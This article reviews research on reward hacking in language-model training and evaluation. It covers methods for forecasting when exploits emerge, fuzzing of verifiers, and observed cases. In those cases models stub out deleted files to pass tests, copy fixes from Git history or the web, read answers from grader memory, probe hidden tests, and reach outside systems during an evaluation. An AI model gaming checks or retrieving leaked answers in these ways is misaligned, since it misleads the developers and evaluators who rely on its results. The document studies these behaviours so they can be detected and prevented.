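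A good opening often leads to exploits but is also one the studied model might plausibly have written. EleutherAI takes its openings from a *donor model*, a copy of the studied model fine-tuned on exploits with the reasoning left out. When the group let the donor reason again, it still exploited about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally revealed the intention. The donor's reasoning still resembled the original model's because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly. EleutherAI calls this method *reasoning interpolation*. The donor's five-word openings led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and were typically about 400,000 times more probable under the studied model.

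The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some types of exploit, saved checkpoints, and tested each checkpoint on other types. They compared the estimates with exploit rates from ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

EleutherAI says the early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The first measured rate is uncertain because the group saw only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lowest rate consistent with that count is about 8,000 times the estimate. The 110% figure is above the maximum possible probability, probably because a few attempts had very large weights.

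The formula is correct on average only because it gives very large weight to openings that the source almost never produces. If the model usually reaches the exploit through such openings, a sample of ordinary size will miss them and the estimate will be far too low.

EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had none of these words in their reasoning, and at checkpoint 44 the share was 16.7% of 192. A keyword search can miss intentions expressed in other words, but most early exploits seem to have been accidents in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. The donor's openings all began with an intention to exploit, which the model rarely had at that stage.

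The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, the group fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would eventually pass 10%. With the longer of two observation periods, the slopes ranked all six types that passed 10% above all ten that did not. Slopes based on Claude's openings did no better than chance. But eight of the ten that did not pass 10% came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly measured whether the slopes could distinguish an exploit-trained model from one trained on something else.

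EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, because it took less compute and was more predictable. Fine-tuning can teach a model an exploit that it never samples, so a trend that predicts the effect of fine-tuning may not predict the effect of reinforcement learning.

A low estimate gives very little assurance that a run will be free of exploits. The estimate at the first checkpoint implies 0.0002 exploits in a run of 76,800 rollouts, while the measured rate implies 22. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't be used to certify a training run as unlikely to produce reward hacking.

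### Asking the model what the tests will accept

Beigi and colleagues also found that exploits began before the model showed any clear intention to exploit, this time during actual reinforcement learning. In one list-sorting task, the model at step 40 returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning treated this as a valid answer. At step 140, it did the same but wrote that this would pass the tests without solving the problem. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model's reasoning treated as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

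They used this growing understanding as a warning signal. At each checkpoint, they showed the model solutions that pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones, and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what mechanism it exploited. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The signal is the share of solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

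The signal passed 35% at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, and nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. The signal also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in under 5% of attempts, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 5% if the signal was low and 37% if it was high.

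Some of that difference may come from training time alone. Both the signal and hacking rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high signal is usually later in training and closer to the onset. Comparing checkpoints with the same current hack rate doesn't remove this problem. A fairer test would also compare checkpoints from the same training step across runs.

The signal measures what the policy has learned, not whether exploits still increase the reward. Hacking almost disappeared after the switch to a reward based on the complete tests, but the signal stayed at about 73%, so someone relying on it alone would have expected heavy hacking.

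A low signal was more informative. When the signal was below 10%, the hack rate stayed close to zero at every later point the researchers checked, up to about 60 steps ahead. This result covers only three known exploits, because the researchers chose which solutions to ask about. It also assumes that the model understands an exploit before using it often, since the signal would not rise if an exploit spread while the model still believed it was solving the task.

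### Simulating the training run

Lyu and colleagues forecast onset with an exposure measure based only on the initial rate of rewards. In their two-pattern runs, the winning exploits earned rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times that rate before onset. A better forecast would have to account for how each update changes the next batch of rollouts.

*SimHack* describes a simulator that does this without running a language model. For each training problem, it tracks the shares of attempts that are correct, hacking or neither. Samples from the starting policy supply the initial shares. Each simulated step then has four parts:

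1. Take the problems that the training schedule assigns to this step.
2. Draw simulated attempts at each problem, usually 16, according to its current shares.
3. Score each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the shares for every problem, including those not used in this step.

In simplified form, the update is

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t)

where S_t contains the shares, B_t is the batch of simulated attempts, and ⊙ means that each share has its own multiplier. The multiplier α strengthens or weakens a behaviour in proportion to its current share. The term β is an addition that can raise hacking on a problem where it has hardly occurred, because of hacks sampled on other problems. The researchers estimate both from step-by-step records of real runs.

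The working version adds one offset to the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to "neither", and another to the logarithm of the ratio of correct attempts to "neither". If a problem starts with 20% correct attempts, 0.1% hacks and 79.9% neither, and the offset for correct attempts is zero, a hacking offset of 3 raises hacks to 2% and an offset of 6 raises them to 29%.

The records cover 325 runs under 33 training recipes. A recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. In most runs, the model could override the test function. In the rest, the checker ran only the examples in the prompt, so hard-coding their answers earned full reward. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

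For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast onset under eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared these forecasts with predictions from real training, which used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others.

| Source of the forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation with real onsets |
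|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulation forecast a recipe's onset better than real runs of the same recipe did. This is probably because onset varies so much between repeated runs that the median of five poorly predicts the median of another five, while the simulator can generate 100 runs for each recipe with almost no compute.

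Both methods had an error of exactly zero on the recipe with a low learning rate. Its runs most likely never reached 50% hacking, in which case the researchers record the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The simulator had almost no advantage in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking begins needs that figure more than the median onset step.

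Onset varied widely across the eight recipes, even though all of them started from the same policy and so had the same starting hack rate. A forecast based on that rate alone would have been the same for all eight. Onset tended to come sooner with more attempts per problem, which give a rare exploit more chances to appear. It also came fairly early when the easy problems came first, perhaps because the hard problems, where honest solutions compete less, were then concentrated late in training.

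Early in the runs that rewarded hard-coding, wrong programs that happened to fit the visible examples were fairly common among attempts that passed only those examples. Blatant hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated. A plausible explanation is that hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, so rewarding it on one problem encourages it on all the others, while a wrong algorithm that happens to fit two examples is useful for only one problem. The simulator's ranking of problems by how much hacks on them affected other problems fits this explanation. The top-ranked problem was about grid colouring, and its sample program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

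The researchers then used the simulator to choose the order of the problems. They designed several orders by hand, selected four by their simulated onset, and trained real models on them. Onset, the point at which half of a model's attempts were hacks, came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The loophole, the starting policy and the set of problems were the same throughout.

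The comparison exaggerates what the simulator contributed. One of the four ordinary orders put the most hack-prone problems first, and the researchers had designed the selected orders to delay hacking. To find out how much the simulator added to their own judgement, they would have to train on some of the designs it rejected. The simulator probably added something, because the simulated and real onset of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all eight orders.

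The simulator uses information about both the policy and the reward, since real runs with the flawed reward determine how the shares change. A forecast of no onset within a planned run is useful evidence about a known exploit on a known set of problems. If an exploit never appeared in the initial samples, the simulator replaces its zero share with a small positive one, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the forecast then depends partly on that arbitrary value. An exploit with no detector would count as "neither" and never appear in the forecast.

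### Testing the reward without a policy

Developers can also search for flaws in the reward directly. Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts this technique to test a verifier, the program that checks answers and supplies the reward. The method generates many kinds of wrong answers, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments or a program that prints the expected result without computing it. It then runs each answer through the verifier and a stricter version. Any answer that only the original accepts is a candidate exploit.

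Ray tested deliberately faulty verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. The verifiers accepted 83% of these answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls and 56% in programming, while the strict versions accepted none. Because the answers were designed to fool the verifiers, these rates don't predict how often a policy would succeed, but they are more useful for finding repairs. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%, and a check for contradictory answers made no further difference.

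An automated search that was given only the rewards found an exploit within two tries in 98 of 100 trials on tool calls. If 87% of the available answers are exploits, two random picks will include one about 98% of the time, so the result reflects the pool of answers, which Ray wrote, more than how well the search works.

In one test with existing software, jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but this apparently perfect score was misleading because the validator had failed to process any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's errors together with how many inputs it could process and how many it accepted. Even if jsonschema had processed and rejected all 80, the 3/*n* rule would only limit its error rate on similar inputs to about 4%.

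Fuzzing tests the reward without measuring what the policy tends to do. It can find a flaw that the current policy would reach once in a billion attempts but that a later, more capable policy might reach often. However, without knowing how likely the policy is to reach each flaw, a developer can't tell which flaws are urgent. If fuzzing finds no flaws, that result covers only the kinds of wrong answer that somebody thought to generate.

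*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an exploit that such a list might well have missed. Its developers trained an agent with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward, and this training run served as the search that found the exploit. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge inside the verifier, so the verifier accepted wrong results. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a style check.

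### Training a model to find the flaws

Some researchers train a model to find flaws. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares this approach with search methods that take less compute. A model reads a set of regulations and a scoring scheme and proposes a strategy, and a simulator run by another language model scores it. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, so the search has to find a different one. The tests use 32 sets of rules based on real regulations, with later amendments removed, and 40 invented sets with planted loopholes. All the methods had the same number of attempts.

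| Search method | Known loopholes found, real regulations | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeated sampling, model unchanged | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Iterative prompting, model unchanged | 43% | 46% | 51% |

In the paper's most striking comparison, reinforcement learning scored 25 times higher than the best result from iterative prompting. That figure comes from a single environment, about social media engagement, and the score measures how profitable the best strategy was. Reinforcement learning found modestly more loopholes in real regulations and no more in invented ones.

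In the second row, repeated sampling from the unchanged starting model found 54% of the historical loopholes. Unless the two methods found largely different loopholes, the starting model could already find most of those that reinforcement learning found. It may even have memorized some of them, because people have written about many of these loopholes.

Another experiment held the incentive fixed and made the model's attempts less varied by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its choice of words. This cut the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% in three environments. Making the penalties in the scoring scheme up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found in the end. At least in this setting, the variety of the attempts mattered more than the size of the penalties.

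A search of this kind tests the reward and the policy together. Failing to find a loophole is weak evidence that a rule is sound, since reinforcement learning missed 39% of the known historical loopholes. The true share missed is probably higher, because the list contains only loopholes that regulators had noticed.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains an attacker, called the Hacker, against a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a high-scoring response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

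proxy reward + λ log(Auditor's probability) − β × KL divergence from the fine-tuned model

where λ and β are weights. It therefore earns most from responses that score highly, look genuine to the Auditor and stay fairly close to what the original model would write. The Auditor keeps training on the responses that fooled it.

When the researchers trained the Hacker on three kinds of exploit at once, it gamed coding tests 60% of the time, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned model, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36% to 69%. But ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward model reached 61% and 72%, so the Hacker exploited the reward no more often than an ordinary policy. It was mainly useful as a source of labelled exploits. When the researchers retrained the reward model on these, test gaming after ordinary training fell from 61% to 36% in Llama-2-7B. When they used the Auditor to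 reduce suspicious rewards during training, it fell to 22%. The Hacker had evidently found many of the exploits that an ordinary policy would later use.

This is plausible because the Hacker starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, and the KL term keeps it close to that model. A smaller β should let it explore more of the reward model's flaws, including many that the policy would never reach. The developer learns more from a Hacker run that finds no exploits than from a sample of the same size that contains none, because the Hacker's behaviour shifts during training much as the policy's will. But a single run can still miss a rare exploit by chance.

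## Exploits observed in production training and tool-using agents

When a company trains a model for release, nobody plants the loopholes, so the exploits that turn up come from flaws the designers overlooked.

The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* recounts an exploit that OpenAI reported from the training of a frontier reasoning model. The model had to edit a code base until all its tests passed. After an error involving pandas, a data-analysis library, it wrote a stub, which satisfies the code that calls it without doing the real work. It then deleted 19 other files and replaced them with stubs too, until every test passed.

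To do this, the model had to work out what the tests would accept from each missing part. The only access it needed was permission to edit and delete files in the repository. A coding agent also needs that permission for honest work, so a developer can't easily make this exploit unavailable.

### Training environments that contain the answer

Developers build many coding environments from real bug fixes. They take a public project, reset it to its state before a fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. The agent earns its reward if hidden tests pass. But the fix is usually still online. It may also be in the project folder, because resetting a project in Git, the standard system for recording changes to code, does not delete later versions.

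The technical reports *Maco-RL* (2026), *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describe agents that copied the answer.

| Exploit | Access it needs | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the fix from Git history | Later versions left in the repository | *Maco-RL*, *Agent Lightning v1.0* |
| Copy a leftover build of the finished program | Build files left in the folder | *Maco-RL* |
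| Download the corrected source file | Internet | *Agent Lightning v1.0*, *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Install a newer release and read its code | Internet or a package server | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Read the online discussion of the bug | Internet | *MiMo-V2.6* |

Most of these exploits take a few routine commands, so the models could presumably carry them out before reinforcement learning began. In all three projects, the developers responded by deleting or hiding the Git history, and in two they also cut off internet access.

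Several teams found much the same exploits, but this does not clearly favour the reward account over the reach account. The reward account predicts it because the teams' environments had the same flaws, and the reach account predicts it because language models learn from similar text about Git and Python and so start with similar habits.

Xiaomi's search for further loopholes is more informative. The company used a separate "hack agent" to look for exploits in its environments, guided by examples from early experiments. The hack agent found many that the company had not observed during training, and repeated rounds of cleaning and testing exposed more. The environments therefore contained loopholes that training had apparently not found, as the reach account predicts. However, some of these exploits may have appeared in the training records without the company noticing them, and longer training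 might have found the rest.

During the final run, a grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the advantages were calculated. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. Each step had about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1% would be 250 hacks per step. In the seeding experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold from a starting rate of only 0.75% rewarded rollouts. If MiMo's rate was near 1%, withholding the reward probably did much to stop the hacks from spreading.

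Xiaomi also compared training with and without this grader, which ranked passing programs by quality as well. Without it, policies increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. The starting model was the same, so the reward influenced which shortcuts became common.

### Searching for answers that are not there

A model may still look for an answer after the answer has been removed. *Coding or Cheating?* gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three attempts per task. All the models had the same tools and instructions, and they could read files but not change them. They could not copy the fix, because the environment had no internet access and its Git history contained no later versions.

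Nearly all of them still tried. Some looked for later versions in Git's internal storage, then searched the whole disk for another copy of the code. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash made at least one such attempt on nine tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Flash on four and Kimi-K2.7-Code on one. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged on only one of all 20 tasks, the same one as Kimi. The flagged command on that task queried installed packages in response to a build failure, which was probably ordinary engineering.

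The models had the same access but differed greatly in their propensity to use exploits. Some of the difference may come from the counting rules, which place listing the system's installed headers in the most severe category, even though a programmer could have an honest reason to list them.

The paper's explanation is that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible but untested, because the models' training could not be inspected. A model may also remember that a fix exists. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled the corrected FFmpeg code and tried to download it.

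*The Verification Horizon* makes a related distinction between answers that leak from the environment and shortcuts that depend on the policy, and warns that the shortcuts can continue after developers close the known leaks. Evidence from restricting models' access is consistent with this warning, since models still attempted exploits that no longer worked. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, Cursor found that one frontier model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful attempts, and that its score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the Git history and the web. Other audits found that cutting off the internet did not end attempts to retrieve answers, but that prompts naming the forbidden sources reduced them.

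### METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Some of the most elaborate exploits come from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program searched the grader's memory for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation the grader needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

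This exploit requires detailed knowledge of Python and graphics processors, and it works only if the agent's program runs alongside the grader. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try them. That seems likely for this exploit but much less likely for downloading a corrected file.

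METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's attempts on the HCAST tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of attempts. METR suggests three possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the agent with different supporting software on the two sets.

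Differences in how METR counted hacks may have added to the gap. On RE-Bench, METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every attempt at the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. On HCAST, it relied on another language model to flag suspicious attempts, and that model could miss hacks.

These tests gave o3 no reward, so its behaviour is evidence of habits it had already acquired. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because earlier training might have instilled the habit. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs.

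A year later, cheating had become common enough to disrupt METR's main measure of ability. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can run. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different results:

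| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

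When a model cheats on a task, observers cannot tell whether it could have solved the task honestly. Cheating therefore distorts measures of skill, which makes it hard to test whether more skilful models exploit more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, but METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If that judgement is right, greater skill alone is unlikely to explain the cheating rate.

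METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in a cyber evaluation reached outside systems, apparently to understand how they were being scored.

### Changing the access or the task but not the model

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, comes closer to isolating the effect of available actions. Its main tasks fall into four families, including analysing logs and speeding up a program, each with six steps. Agents have a shell, Python and a folder of files, but no internet access. Every task has an honest solution. The benchmark records each command and file access, so it can detect an exploit even when the final answer is correct.

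In one log-analysis task, o3 had to find certain request identifiers in a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead copied the identifiers in two calls from a metadata file that the instructions had not mentioned.

The benchmark has a standard and a harder version of each step. These are the results for eight of the 13 models:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
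|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The smallest rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. Thaman reports a 0.4% rate for DeepSeek-V3 on one family, but ten instances with six steps each make only 60 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The large differences between models are more credible than the small ones.

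DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their exploit rates on the same tasks, with the same tools, differ by a factor of more than 20. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of their later training differs, not just the use of reinforcement learning.

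The most direct evidence on access comes from restricting which files the agent could reach. Normally, the agent could find task-related metadata and sometimes alter files used in grading. Under the restriction, it could see only read-only inputs for the current step and its own work folders. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 4.1%.

This is a reduction of 37%. Leaked information and tampering, the two kinds of exploit that the restriction obstructs most directly, made up 43% of all exploits, so most agents that lost these options seem not to have switched to another exploit. But the benchmark does not train the models. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a successful exploit during training, the model learned a different one, so the same restriction might reduce exploits less in training.

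Three other measures, including stricter checks on the output, also reduced exploits. With all four in place, the exploit rate was 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. This larger reduction does not show the effect of access alone, because some of the measures also changed what the grader would accept.

In the harder versions, a successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The harder versions also contain more decoy files, which the file restriction treats as exploitable, so the available exploits may not have stayed exactly the same, although Thaman says they did. Still, each model kept the same skills and permissions, so the rise is further evidence that difficulty encourages exploits.

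Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Some increase is inevitable because a longer chain gives the agent more opportunities to exploit. At five steps, 8.1% of chains contained an exploit, the rate expected if the agent had about a 1.7% chance of exploiting at each step. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step, which is the first one the grader checks against data the agent cannot see.

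### Differences that observation cannot separate

Such comparisons within a single model are rare. Most observations compare different models, and a newer model usually differs from an older one in skill, propensity, tools and training at once. In the simulator experiments, researchers could give the same agent finer actions and retrain it, but outside researchers cannot do that with o3. Even MacDiarmid and colleagues, who worked on production training at Anthropic, supplied their models with knowledge of the hacks.

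Exploit rates also vary with the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1% for the same model in tests by the company Gray Swan. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A rate from one benchmark therefore does not measure a model's general propensity to cheat.

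Training logs record only the exploits that a policy tries. They can show that a model copied fixes from Git, but not how many other loopholes it missed, or whether it missed them because it lacked the skill or because it never tried them. Xiaomi found some unused loopholes only because it had another agent look for them. Developers also repair environments between runs, so an exploit may disappear from later logs because it no longer works or because the policy has changed.

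Outsiders see only what developers disclose. Xiaomi says it kept cleaning its environments until its hack agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. But *Coding or Cheating?* cites a post by the company Vals AI, which says in the post's title that two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If both claims concern the same tasks, they are hard to reconcile.

Independent evaluators have limits too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

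The Decoder reports that after the cyber evaluation incident, METR called for investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Investigators would need deep access. To separate the effect of the behaviours the model could produce from the effect of the reward, they would need at least the model from before the run, the reward used in training and a sample of early rollouts.
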